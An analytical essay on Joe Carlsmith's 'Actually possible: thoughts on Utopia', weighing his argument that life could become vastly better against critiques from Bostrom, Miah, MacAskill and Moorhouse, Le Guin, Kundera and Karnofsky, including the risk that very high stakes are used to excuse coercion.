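# Joe Carlsmith's "Actually possible: thoughts on Utopia" and the case for imagining good futures

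## What does the essay say?

Joe Carlsmith's *Actually possible: thoughts on Utopia* (2021) is a short philosophical essay about how good life could become. Carlsmith wrote it for his blog, Hands and Cities, and cross-posted it on 18 January 2021 to the Effective Altruism Forum, the main online discussion board of the effective altruism movement. Members of the movement try to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and argument. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith shares this worry, and in this essay he writes about that potential.

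At the time, Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He had joined full-time at the start of 2019 to investigate the beliefs behind its priorities, especially beliefs about advanced AI, but he noted on leaving that he did most of the writing on his website outside that job. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He works there on Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and he holds an Oxford doctorate in philosophy, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*.

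Carlsmith uses "Utopia" to mean a profoundly good future. Thomas More coined the word in 1516 for an imaginary island with its own laws and customs, and people still mostly use it for a perfect society or a plan for one. Carlsmith takes his looser sense from *Letter from Utopia*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008). In the letter, a possible future self of the reader writes from Utopia and begs the reader to help bring it about. This future self denies that Utopia is a place or a way of organising society, and offers no blueprint. Carlsmith doesn't promise perfection, and he thinks a Utopia that people built would be a particular physical world with its own frictions, whose inhabitants would still have to share out resources and deal with conflicts.

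The essay has four parts. Carlsmith first describes concrete Utopias, which people imagine in specific, human-scale terms, and then sublime Utopias, which people imagine as largely beyond present understanding. He next answers the charge that hopes on this scale are religion in disguise. Finally, he considers whether such hopes deserve attention now, and advises against detailed planning.

### Two claims

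Carlsmith opens by saying that life in the future could be profoundly good, which he calls an extremely important fact that people often underestimate. He grants that many accept it in principle, but thinks they lose sight of it when they imagine society's most glaring problems fixed and ask what could come next. Even if war, poverty and the other obvious troubles of the present were gone, he thinks, moving from that world to the best possible future would be more like waking up than like leaving a mediocre job for a beach holiday.

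Carlsmith thinks most of the possible improvement to the world would remain to be made even after we solved today's problems. This claim goes much further than the nearly universal view that a world without war and hunger would be better than ours. If solving today's problems would bring us close to the best possible world, we wouldn't need a separate idea of Utopia.

His other claim is that humanity and its descendants could actually build such a future, given enough patience and wisdom. He calls this the most important fact about Utopia. Utopia is possible, he writes, in the way that laptops were possible before anyone had invented them, or in the way that a person who wants ice cream can find a way to get some by the end of next week. The laptop is the better guide to what he means, since he has in mind a very long project and says that people would have to avoid ruining their chances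 along the way. Anybody can get ice cream with means already at hand, but the laptop took generations of work that no one in, say, 1800 could have planned. He makes an exception for "certain exotic scenarios", which he does not spell out.

A reader could accept either claim and reject the other. Someone might agree that a vastly better life is physically possible but doubt that real governments and people would ever get there, or might trust humanity to build whatever physics allows but expect the result to be only a pleasanter version of the present. Carlsmith spends far more of the essay on the value claim. On feasibility, he mainly says that the path is physically open, and he doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to take it.

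Carlsmith also limits the essay to the quality of life in Utopia. He refers readers to *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, for the question of how much of that life there could be. A well-known argument for the importance of the long-term future relies instead on enormous numbers of future lives. Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), gives an example. Bostrom imagines trillions of digital minds flourishing across the cosmos. He reasons that if that future has even a one per cent chance of coming about, then reducing an existential threat by a billionth of a billionth of one per cent is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives today. Carlsmith's essay doesn't depend on such calculations, and his value claim could be true of a future with no more people than are alive now.

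Carlsmith also doesn't assume that any of the necessary technology is near. Someone who expects no great advances for a thousand years could still accept all his claims about what is possible.

### Concrete Utopias

Carlsmith's first example of a concrete Utopia comes from a friend who hopes, if he lives to see Utopia, to sit on a giant pile of pizza and play video games all day. Carlsmith suspects that the friend is at least partly joking. Most literary Utopias are also concrete, but they describe reformed institutions, such as common property or freer sexual customs. The Utopias that people imagine for themselves tend to resemble their current lives with the problems removed and more of the best parts, in a favourite style such as pastoral or punk rock.

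A common objection to pictures of utopia is that they fail to attract. George Orwell made it in the magazine *Tribune*, under the name John Freeman (1943), when he wrote that all efforts to describe permanent happiness had failed. Orwell thought the Cratchits, the poor family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, sound happy in a way that the citizens of *News from Nowhere*, William Morris's novel of a socialist future, do not. He explained that the Cratchits have enough to eat for once and that Christmas comes only once a year.

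Carlsmith does not share this objection. He even finds Omelas fairly appealing once the child is left out. (Omelas is the joyful city in a story by Ursula Le Guin, where everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery.) More importantly, he thinks that how well people can describe or imagine a perfect society is very weak evidence about how good a society could be. That seems right, since a writer may fail to make lasting happiness convincing because fiction thrives on trouble. But Orwell's remarks about the Cratchits also suggest that happiness itself depends on contrast with hardship. If so, people would struggle to stay happy in any Utopia they built. Carlsmith does not discuss this. Bostrom comes closer in the 2020 revision of his letter, whose writer concedes that human beings "are not built for lasting bliss" and treats this as a fact about how they are built, which technology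 might change.

Concrete Utopias bother Carlsmith because they are too small. They are familiar and easy to understand, and he sees no reason why the best possible future should be either. He illustrates the mistake with a remark from Bostrom that closes the profile in The New Yorker. Bostrom imagines the great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing, as a reason in favour, that humans could have a lot of bananas. Humans can have all the bananas they want, Bostrom adds, but there is more to being human than that.

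The example is a good one because the apes' prediction was correct. Carlsmith grants that any detailed picture of the future is likely to turn out false and that people who draw one are often overconfident, but the apes made a different mistake. They measured a new form of life by the best thing in the old one, and so left out science, music, friendship through language, and everything else an ape could not have listed. A person who thinks of Utopia as a life with unlimited pizza makes roughly the same mistake.

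When Bostrom made this remark, he was also warning against confidence in strange futures. He had just described a distant future in which trillions of digital minds merge into a sort of soup. He said he did not know whether this would be desirable, and that he wanted to avoid deciding, from his own limited experience and limited brain, what form of civilisation would be best a billion years from now. So the apes' mistake is no reason to prefer any particular strange future to a familiar one, since a detailed vision of planet-sized brains could be just as parochial as a vision of plentiful pizza.

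Carlsmith still sees uses for concrete Utopias. They can help people feel that a better world is possible and think through political alternatives. But he objects when people begin to believe that the best futures would really be like these Utopias, because they will then greatly underestimate how good and how different the future could be.

### Enhancement and the space of possible minds

Carlsmith thinks the best future would be very unlike the present because of enhancement, which means changing bodies or minds so that they can do, understand or feel more than humans now can. Concrete Utopias mostly leave enhancement out, and he finds this understandable, since people have trouble imagining abilities they lack. Bostrom's letter uses music to show the difficulty. Its writer asks the reader to imagine a world from which all music has vanished, and then to notice that music depends on human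 ears as much as on instruments. There might be other harmonies that nobody yet has the ears to hear. Similarly, a species without hearing could plan its own Utopia very carefully and still leave out music.

The same letter names three changes needed to reach Utopia: much longer and safer lives, greater powers of thought, and a higher level of well-being. Carlsmith says that people should approach any fundamental change to the human condition with extreme caution, and he does not adopt this list as a programme. But he thinks the case for enhancement is extremely strong once people can do it safely and ethically, and that we know of few deep limits to how far it could go.

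Carlsmith acknowledges that his complaint about concrete Utopias depends heavily on allowing human biology and human minds to change. If they had to stay as they are, pictures built from present experience would be more likely to capture what is possible. People who reject enhancement therefore have much less reason to accept that such pictures are too small. Some of them would say that a future full of enhanced beings would not be a Utopia at all. Carlsmith disagrees, but he sets the question aside, even though it is a large one. A reader who thinks that a good human life needs human limits will disagree with him here, before he discusses sublime Utopias.

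Carlsmith's confidence about enhancement rests on an outlook he calls the "vastness of mind-space aesthetic". Mind-space is the range of all possible minds, of which human minds are a few examples. People learned from astronomy that the universe is far larger than their everyday sense of distance suggested, and Carlsmith thinks they should expect a similar correction about minds. When asked to compare a very advanced AI with a human, for example, people may think of the mathematician John von Neumann beside the dim-witted cartoon father Homer Simpson. Carlsmith would have them think of a human beside an ant, and he considers even that grossly inadequate. Bostrom made a similar point to The New Yorker, saying that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so a gap that looks wide to humans may be trivial for anyone trying to build a mind.

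Carlsmith applies this change of scale to the quality of life. If human minds are only a tiny fraction of the minds that are possible, then the kinds of life humans have known may also be a tiny fraction of what is possible, and the best of them may fall far short of the best possible life.

"Aesthetic" is a fair word for this outlook, because Carlsmith presents it as a way of seeing and does not derive it from premises. The vast range of possible minds is a good reason to think that the future could be very different from the present, but it leaves open whether the future could be much better. A range that large would presumably also include lives far worse than any human has lived, and minds that care nothing about people. Carlsmith himself remarks that the same outlook underlies many worries about AI.

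### Sublime Utopias

Anyone who takes the apes' mistake seriously may stop describing Utopia and say only that it surpasses understanding. Carlsmith calls such visions sublime Utopias, choosing "sublime" to suggest "beyondness" as well as greatness. People who imagine a sublime Utopia openly admit that their vision is inadequate, and use it to point to something beyond it that they have not understood.

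He explains the contrast with two versions of heaven. In the concrete version, angels sing hymns and people are with their families again. The sublime version is eternal union with God in perfect love, which no finite mind can comprehend. Someone who doesn't like hymns might object to the concrete version, though Carlsmith thinks the hymns could be very good. The sublime version avoids this kind of objection, but partly because nobody knows what it would be like. It is disconnected from the things people care about, such as seeing a dead parent again, so it excites them less. Similarly, a hell of separation from God frightens people much less than a hell of torture.

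A sublime Utopia runs less risk of being parochial than a concrete one because it gives less detail, but the more detail it gives up, the emptier and less appealing it becomes. In the extreme case, Carlsmith says, there is only pure light and nothing to see. This is also a practical problem, because people who cannot say anything about what they hope for will find it hard to care whether it happens, and harder still to explain to others why it should matter to them.

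The best sublime Utopia that Carlsmith has come across is Bostrom's letter. He recommends the 2008 version because the later revision lacks some of his favourite passages. Even in the revision, the letter's writer keeps admitting that he cannot convey what Utopia is like. He tells the reader that their best moment is no closer to life there than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the actual sun. Yet the letter is full of small, homely details. Its inhabitants sprinkle pleasure in their tea and consider a snowman melting in spring tragedy enough. Bostrom evidently did not expect incomprehensibility alone to hold a reader's interest. His letter also suggests that concreteness and sublimity are matters of degree, and that a single vision can have some of each.

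Carlsmith's starting point for imagining utopia is the best moments of people's own lives. To see why, suppose someone had wanted to tell apes the truth about becoming human. Promising them bananas would have been accurate but would have left out almost everything important. Promising them something no ape could grasp would also have been accurate, but would have given them no reason to want it. It would have been better to start with something they already knew and valued, perhaps play or the company of other apes, and tell them it could go much further than they had ever known.

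## Does the argument that life could be vastly better succeed?

Carlsmith calls his method "extrapolating the trajectory of life's best moments". A person notices how life changes at its best, and supposes that it could go much further in that direction. His main example is the peak experience, a moment of unusual joy, love, beauty or clarity that shows how good life can be. He thinks the method also works for relationships, communities and ways of forming beliefs, which sometimes improve just as strikingly. He considers Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* the best example of the method he has found.

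### The letter behind the method

Bostrom published the letter in April 2008, in the journal *Studies in Ethics, Law, and Technology*, about two years after he first drafted it. Its fictional writer signs himself "Your Possible Future Self" and writes on behalf of a whole population. He first asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, such as a burst of inspiration or a long talk with friends on a starry night. In the best such moments, he suggests, people feel that they have been asleep and are now awake, but barely an hour later the "soot" of ordinary life has settled over everything. He says that remembering what is possible for human beings is enough to start in the right direction, even if the reader doesn't understand life in Utopia.

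The writer then describes the three transformations in more detail. To secure life, people must cure disease and ageing, and eventually move their minds to something more durable than a body. To expand cognition, they must improve general intelligence and also special faculties such as humour and the appreciation of music. The third transformation is raising well-being, and he warns that emotions have functions, so removing suffering carelessly may damage the mind it was meant to help. He offers no blueprint or timetable, but he assures the reader that his existence breaks no law of nature.

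In *Reinventing Cockaigne*, Hauskeller (2012) argues that the exuberant rhetoric of Bostrom's letter disguises how little anyone knows about what the life it describes would be like. The objection to the letter is fair, because its narrator is invented and can't give evidence about the future. It has less force against Carlsmith, who relies on readers' own memories and on some facts about brains.

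Carlsmith relies on a passage that Bostrom later cut. It also appears in a blog's repost of Bostrom's letter, *“Letter from Utopia” and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media* (2010). There the writer tells the reader to look again at yellowing photographs and says "you hold the fading proof in your hands". In the 2020 version, the reader wedges a foot in a closing door and feels a faint draught from beyond it. Unlike a draught, which is only a hint, an old photograph is evidence that something really happened. Carlsmith thinks "proof" is the right word.

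### The argument step by step

Carlsmith doesn't number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some people have had extraordinarily good experiences, so life can be at least as good as those experiences.
2. Whatever happens in the brain and body during such an experience is movement in a direction that people care about.
3. Small changes in brain chemistry make a large difference to the quality of experience, and fairly small changes in the structure and size of brains lead from ants to mice, monkeys and humans.
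4. The human brain is nowhere near the limits of physics. It has about 100 billion neurons and runs on about 20 watts, and its signals travel at most at some hundreds of metres per second.
5. So brains, or other physical structures that resemble them in the relevant ways, could go much further in the same direction, and lives far better than any so far are physically possible.

Carlsmith says that we "basically have proof" of step 1. He says that we "basically know" step 5, but admits that this falls short of strict proof.

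The argument assumes little. It doesn't require mystical experiences to reveal anything about the universe, or consciousness to be more than what brains do. Step 4 is also hard to dispute, since light travels about a million times faster than a nerve signal. The doubtful parts are step 2 and the inference to step 5.

### From good moments to good lives

Even step 1 is limited, because a wonderful evening proves only that such an evening is possible. A life lasts much longer, and it might not be possible or even desirable to fill one with such evenings. Andy Miah, who writes about the ethics of human enhancement, raised this doubt in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (Miah, 2007), a reply to Bostrom. He wrote that it had not occurred to him that life would be better as uninterrupted bliss. He and his partner had come through hardship together, and he could not separate their shared happiness from that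 hardship. He also could not think of his life in terms of a "best experience", because he had learned valuable things from very banal moments.

Carlsmith gave a partial answer in an August 2021 interview with Spencer Greenberg for the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt*. Greenberg suggested imagining the most beautiful sunset of one's life, shared with the people one loves most, but a hundred times as intense and as frequent. Carlsmith was reluctant to be so specific. He uses such moments as pointers to what is possible, and doesn't propose that anyone repeat them all day. When Greenberg brought up psychedelic drugs as an existence proof, Carlsmith said that they might be one for some people but that the argument didn't depend on them. He thought it could also rest on everyday love and joy, or on quiet moments that are precious without being dramatic.

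This answers much of Miah's objection, because a long marriage that deepens through difficulty also shows life moving in a good direction. But it makes the argument harder to check than a definite proposal, such as repeating a sunset a hundred times, because a pointer can point to many things and Carlsmith declines to say which.

Life could also improve a great deal outside its best moments. Greenberg described a study in which researchers contacted people at random moments and asked whether they would want that moment on a playlist that would replay forever after they died. About 70 per cent of the time they said no. If people could live so that they said yes 90 per cent of the time, life would be much better, even without any new kinds of experience. This hope is more modest than Carlsmith's, and the evidence for it is much stronger.

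### Does value grow with capacity?

The argument infers room for improvement in value from physical room for improvement, but the two may differ enormously. Suppose the physical capacity of a human brain and the value of the best human moment are both 1, and capacity, *c*, then grows a millionfold. The table gives the value of the best moment under three invented rules: value grows in proportion to capacity (*c*), value rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in capacity (1 + log₁₀ *c*), or value approaches a ceiling of 2 (2*c* / (*c* + 1)).

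| Capacity | Proportional | Logarithmic | Ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 1.998 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 7 | just under 2 |

Depending on the column, a millionfold improvement makes the best moment a million times better, seven times better or not quite twice as good. Step 4 gives a reason to expect that minds could reach the table's lower rows, but it doesn't help us choose between the columns.

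Step 3 supports the argument a little. Drugs and moods show that the quality of experience can change sharply within the range of an existing brain, but this is little evidence of how much better experience could get beyond that range. The comparison between species is better evidence, because larger and more complex brains made new goods possible, such as music and mathematics. But the comparison stops at humans, who are also the ones judging which lives are better. And even people who are certain that a human life contains far more good than an ant's would rarely say the difference is proportional to the number of neurons.

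Carlsmith sees this weakness. He thinks that if his claims about "un-swum oceans" are false, the most likely reason is that human values are "small", so that people don't or can't value anything very different in depth and intensity from what they have now. The second and third columns show possible numerical versions of this. He then turns to the figures for neurons, watts and signal speeds, which support his view that the range of possible minds is large but don't address the doubt about values.

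Small values would weaken the argument less than one might expect, though. If an ordinary moment today scores 0.1 on the same scale, a life lived mostly near the ceiling of 2 would be about twenty times better than an ordinary life, moment for moment, and a life at the level of today's peaks would be ten times better. So Carlsmith could be wrong about the oceans and still be right that life could be vastly better, as long as people could stay near the top of the range, which makes Miah's doubt about lasting bliss more important here than any fact about the speed of nerves.

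It is hard to say what "twenty times better" means. One definition appears in MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse. They call one future more than twice as good as another if an even chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guarantee of the second. They apply this to a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people at any time, with no war and very little suffering, which closely resembles the repaired version of the present that Carlsmith thinks people settle for. If the best future were twenty times better than that, even a one in ten chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would be better than the common-sense utopia for certain. Most people would find this bizarre, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say that it seems so. (They add that a person could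 hope for such a gamble to be taken and still think it wrong to take it with other people's lives.)

They nevertheless conclude that most plausible moral views put the common-sense utopia far below the best future. In one illustration, it is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on a view where value has no upper limit, and 0.8 on a view where it has one. Carlsmith's claim that most of the possible improvement would remain after today's problems were solved holds only on the first view. But the very low scores are largely due to the size of the civilisations being compared. If value is proportional to the resources that people use well, an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Carlsmith sets quantity aside, so he can't use this reasoning.

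MacAskill and Moorhouse have less evidence about quality. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky, who said much the same about the bliss that came with his epilepsy. They suspect both men of exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the best human experiences differ that much, a ceiling just above them looks less likely, since it would be a coincidence. Still, intensity isn't the same as value, and people remember their best moments poorly, as Carlsmith and Bostrom both stress.

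### Do the good directions stay together?

Step 2 refers to a direction that people care about, but a peak experience usually contains several good things at once. Someone who falls in love may feel joy, understand another person better and get something they have long wanted. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes a life go well. Hedonists say that only the quality of conscious experience matters, others say that getting what one wants matters, and others add goods such as knowledge and friendship. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that these theories have similar practical implications today, because health, money and education help on all of them. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between, for example, filling the world with beings in constant bliss who know nothing and love nobody, and filling it with people who strive and create but enjoy life less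 than they might. Each choice would, on at least one of these theories, waste almost all the value that was possible.

They compare the theories to curves that pass through the same few points and then diverge. For example, the formulas *y* = *x* and *y* = *x* − *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) give the same answers when *x* is 0, 1 or 2, but when *x* is 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives −710. Nobody could tell the formulas apart using only the first three points, and human experience so far may not be enough to tell the theories apart either.

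This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use peak experiences as a guide, but it does much less harm to the conclusion that vastly better lives are possible. If hedonism is true, such a life would have far more joy, and if knowledge and friendship matter too, it would be a different life. Carlsmith needs only one of these lives to be physically possible. He explicitly avoids saying which dimension matters, and his conclusion survives because of that vagueness.

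The goods may also depend on each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. If a life works in the same way, improving it enormously in one respect would achieve little, and a vastly better life would have to be better in many respects at once. Such a life would be harder to create, though it seems physically possible.

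### Would people recognise it?

Carlsmith thinks Utopia would be strange but in a sense recognisable. If people really understood and experienced it, he writes, they would see in it what first moved them in love, joy and beauty. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted this. The reader argued that great apes would not have the revelatory experiences humans have with art even if someone showed them every work ever made, and questioned why present-day humans should recognise the experiences available in Utopia.

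Carlsmith's condition saves his claim by changing who does the recognising. He says that people would recognise Utopia if they "really understood" it, not that they would approve of it on a visit. An ape that really understood a painting might well find in it something of what it had enjoyed in play or in colour, but it would need a very different brain and might hardly count as an ape any more.

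That may be acceptable. A baby can't judge whether adult life is worth having, but an adult can see that some of the baby's delights have lasted and grown. Bostrom's letter-writer compares the change to this kind of growth. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes the claim that some lives with greatly enhanced capacities would be very good from the claim that it could be good for existing people to change into beings who live them. The ape example challenges only the second claim, because an ape could reasonably wonder what it would gain if the being who ended up admiring a painting were someone else.

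The changed person's approval is also weak evidence by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that future people could engineer their own preferences, or their children's, until they were delighted with mediocre lives. So the understanding Carlsmith has in mind must come from seeing more, not from having one's standards adjusted, and it would be difficult to tell these apart from the outside. People might also refuse a future they would endorse if they understood it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many people to see their own idealised, more reflective selves as undesirably alien, and they refer to a later essay by Carlsmith on this problem.

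Carlsmith also suggests that some excellent forms of consciousness may be utterly unlike anything any creature on Earth has known. His method can't support this, because it extrapolates in directions we already know, and a wholly unknown good wouldn't lie in any of them. His only support for such goods is the general thought that the range of possible minds is vast.

### Possible, reachable and likely

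Something can be physically possible even if nobody ever finds a way to make it. For example, there may be a molecule that would cure a particular disease and that chemists could assemble tomorrow if they knew its structure. They can find it only if the time and money available are enough for a successful search, and they are likely to find it only if someone also does the searching. Carlsmith's five steps concern only physical possibility. He also says that people could build Utopia, given patience and wisdom, but he gives little argument for this. His comparison with laptops adds little support, since he chose it from among the inventions that succeeded.

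In the Clearer Thinking interview, Carlsmith was more careful about how far life could improve. He finds the idea of an endless journey into deeper and deeper good compelling, and some people imagine heaven that way. But he thinks Utopia would still have limits, so the journey might be long but could not be infinite.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss in much more detail whether the best futures are reachable. They think these futures are a narrow target, because one serious moral mistake, for instance about the treatment of digital minds, could lose most of the value. People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people may not aim at the best future. Even with extremely capable AI advisers, people who start from different values may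 reach different conclusions, and many may not care what the advisers conclude. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives this century, at 5 to 10 per cent of the best that is feasible.

This figure compares the future's expected value with the value of the best possible future, so it doesn't directly measure the chance of what Carlsmith calls Utopia. He uses the word for any profoundly good future, even one that falls far short of the best. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* makes a similar point, that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren or hollow. An expected value of 7 per cent could mean that people are certain to get a future 7 per cent as good as the best, which might easily be a Utopia in Carlsmith's sense. It could also mean a 7 per cent chance of the best future and a 93 per cent chance of one worth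 almost nothing.

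## Is it good to think about Utopia, and in how much detail?

Carlsmith's essay mixes lyrical and plain passages. In the lyrical ones he writes about oceans, symphonies, bonfires and suns, and compares going from a repaired present to the best future with walking out of a cave under an open sky. In the plain ones he writes about laptops and ice cream, and a "plain old atoms-and-stuff" universe in which people have itchy feet and dishes to wash. He needs the plain passages because he wants readers to believe that the wonderful things belong to the same world as the dishes. But many readers will find the lyrical passages preachy.

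### The religious objection

Critics of grand technological hopes sometimes call them the "rapture of the nerds". In some Christian traditions, the Rapture is when Christ takes believers up from the earth, so the phrase suggests that people who think themselves hard-headed are hoping for a kind of heaven without admitting it.

Carlsmith replies that his hope rests on an argument about brains that assumes nothing supernatural. He also denies that a religious tone is a fault, because hope, wonder, humility and a sense of purpose seem to him fitting attitudes to a possibility this large, even a purely physical one. The love and wisdom of Utopia would be part of nature but still far beyond people today, and he points out that people have developed ways of reaching beyond themselves mainly through religion. He adds that readers who dislike these attitudes can do without them, as long as they don't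 also shrink their idea of what is possible.

Carlsmith admits that people can easily picture Utopia like heaven, as a place where nobody wants anything, and forget that a real one would have frictions and limits. Nobody can promise that it would last forever, or that it will come at all. A believer can trust God to provide heaven, but people will get Utopia only if they or their descendants build it, so it makes sense to hope for it without being confident that it will come.

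Carlsmith has answered the taunt if it means that Utopia is supernatural. But it may mean that people believe in Utopia because they want to, as many have believed in paradises before. Removing the supernatural doesn't answer that charge, because a claim about neurons can also be wishful thinking. The only remedy is to check the argument, and its weakest part is the assumption that value keeps growing as minds grow.

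### Distraction, terror and discontent

Carlsmith considers the objection that people can improve the world without knowing how good it could become, since they can feed the hungry, prevent wars, and keep moving in the right direction. He answers that the possibility of Utopia is a basic fact about our situation, worth being clear about for the same mundane reasons as any other fact that might affect a decision. He also thinks it changes the kind of victory people believe they are fighting for. The objection is right about most good work, since a doctor treating malaria gains nothing by thinking about Utopia. A sense of direction is enough when people can correct their mistakes, but not when a mistake could end all further progress, because the loss would then include everything good that could have followed.

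The political objection is more serious. Attempts to build an ideal society have produced badly planned cities and failed communes, and at worst purges and mass murder. Carlsmith quotes the Czech novelist Milan Kundera, who said that totalitarianism is also "the dream of paradise", a dream of harmony in which everyone shares one will and keeps no secrets. Once rulers start to build this paradise, he says, some people stand in the way, so the rulers build a little gulag beside it. Carlsmith's quotation ends there, but Ursula Le Guin, in *A Non-Euclidean View of California as a Cold Place to Be*, includes one more sentence, in which Kundera says that the gulag keeps growing while the paradise next to it becomes smaller and poorer. A fanatic could accept the shorter quotation and still argue that paradise justifies a small gulag, but in the longer one Kundera denies that the gulag achieves anything.

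Carlsmith answers that people shouldn't try to design Utopia now. This answer deals fairly well with the historical cases he has in mind, because the people responsible had a plan and believed their own movement was finally carrying it out. Someone who admits they don't know what Utopia looks like will find it harder to say who doesn't belong there.

Carlsmith doesn't separately answer the complaint that dreaming of Utopia is greedy because people should appreciate what they have instead of wanting more. He could have said that his method starts from gratitude, since it asks people to look closely at the best moments they have had. But a person can remember a wonderful evening fondly and still find the next morning duller, and Carlsmith himself describes ordinary life after such moments as numb and thin.

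### Le Guin and the wish to control

Carlsmith borrows adjectives from Le Guin, such as "Euclidean", "European", "masculine" and "expanding", to describe what Utopia has been, though he agrees with her that it need not be like this. Le Guin wrote her essay as a lecture, for La Jolla in April 1982, in memory of the literary scholar Robert C. Elliott. She argues that from Plato onwards utopia has been "yang", the active principle in Chinese thought, which she describes as bright, dry, aggressive, advancing and hot. She takes "euclidean" from Elliott, who took it from Dostoevsky and used it for a mind obsessed with regulating all life by reason and making people happy whatever the cost. She thinks nobody can live in the plans for somewhere else that such a mind produces.

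Her main example is California. White settlers saw it as a golden wilderness waiting for them, but people already lived there and had named every hill, creek and good-sized boulder. The settlers killed or displaced many of these peoples, and even some of their names for themselves have been lost. This example is a bigger problem for Carlsmith's position than the planned cities are, because most of the settlers had no blueprint. A general picture of something golden ahead was enough to stop them from seeing what was already there.

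Le Guin tries to imagine a "yin" utopia, which would be dark, wet, yielding, cyclical and cold. The society she describes has a modest standard of living and a low, constant birth rate, takes care of its natural resources, and bases its politics on consent. She doesn't ask anyone to smash machines or give up hope, but she can't see how any further technology would bring this society closer. She also retells a story from a professor in Arlington, Texas, who asked his students how they would turn the city into utopia with unlimited money and support. One woman, embarrassed, asked him what she should do if she believed Arlington already was utopia.

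Carlsmith advises protecting the chance of Utopia, which he says means "living and loving and working here, in the present". This answers Le Guin's complaint about plans but not her complaint about growth. She thinks the utopian imagination is stuck in a "one-way future consisting only of growth", and extrapolating from life's best moments, as Carlsmith does, also means going further in one direction. The woman from Arlington might accept that her life could contain far more joy and still not want it to. Carlsmith couldn't reply that she had misunderstood him, though he could fairly reply that her contentment doesn't settle the question for people whose lives are bad or who would like to go further.

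Carlsmith returned to the wish for control in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), a series of essays about how beings with different values, including humans and artificial general intelligence, should treat one another. He uses "yang" there much as Le Guin does. He argues that someone who trusts neither nature nor intelligence to produce anything good may come to want extreme control over the universe, and he thinks people should take the traditional wariness of such ambitions seriously. He defends tolerance and respect for other people's boundaries, and he asks how the present generation can influence later ones without tyrannising them. But he doesn't conclude that people should stop trying to steer the future. The series discusses Le Guin's worry at far greater length than the 2021 essay, which deals with it in a few lines.

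### How far the advice goes

Carlsmith concludes that people shouldn't spend much time now working out the details of Utopia, because that task is for a species much wiser and safer than ours. He thinks they should protect Utopia's potential to become real some day, while keeping in mind a basic picture of what is at stake.

Even a picture this general could change some decisions. Suppose humanity's survival is worth 100 units if life can get little better than a repaired present, but 2,000 units if it can get twenty times better than that. A project that raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point is then worth 0.5 units in the first case and 10 in the second. A rival project that relieves present suffering worth 3 units is the better choice only in the first case. This calculation requires a rough estimate of how good Utopia would be, but no knowledge of its customs or institutions.

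The same calculation can also excuse harm. Suppose the only way to raise the chance of survival is to deceive or coerce people, which does 3 units of harm. That harm looks justified if the future is worth 2,000 units, but not if it is worth 100. So leaving out the blueprint removes one source of fanaticism, the urge to force people into a design. But people who believe that everything depends on protecting the future can still come to see anyone who seems to endanger it as an enemy.

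Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is less worried in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*. He opposes the idea that ends justify means, but he doesn't see why it should belong especially to utopian thinking. He notes that people with strong views about today's laws also believe the stakes are high, and that many of them seem happy to reason this way. That is true, but the stakes in most present disputes have some limit, and harm that nobody would accept for a better tax law might seem acceptable for the sake of the whole future.

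Carlsmith repeatedly says that people should pursue enhancement ethically, responsibly and safely, so he evidently wouldn't approve of the coercion in the example. But the essay doesn't explain why the stakes shouldn't override these conditions. One answer is that some acts are wrong however much depends on them. Another, drawn from the Kundera sentence that Carlsmith left out, is that people who do terrible things for the sake of paradise generally don't get it, so the coercion probably wouldn't gain the half a percentage point. Both answers need arguments that a picture of the stakes doesn't provide.

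Protecting Utopia without describing it is also hard, because people need some idea of what would destroy it. They can agree that extinction would, but they may disagree about something like a permanent ban on enhancing human minds. Carlsmith would presumably think the ban had destroyed most of the future's potential, while someone who believes that a good human life needs human limits might think the ban had saved it. The advice works best for dangers that almost every view of the good life counts as disasters, and for postponing irreversible choices until people understand them better.

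### What imagining ideal futures does to people

Carlsmith gives no evidence about how people respond to thoughts of Utopia, but Karnofsky collected some. He gathered the most appealing descriptions of utopias he could find, wrote a few of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them on a five-point scale. No description averaged as high as 4. The best-liked one emphasised freedom: people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with others, and everyone could afford education, housing and entertainment. A utopia built around government was rated very poorly, although most respondents leaned left.

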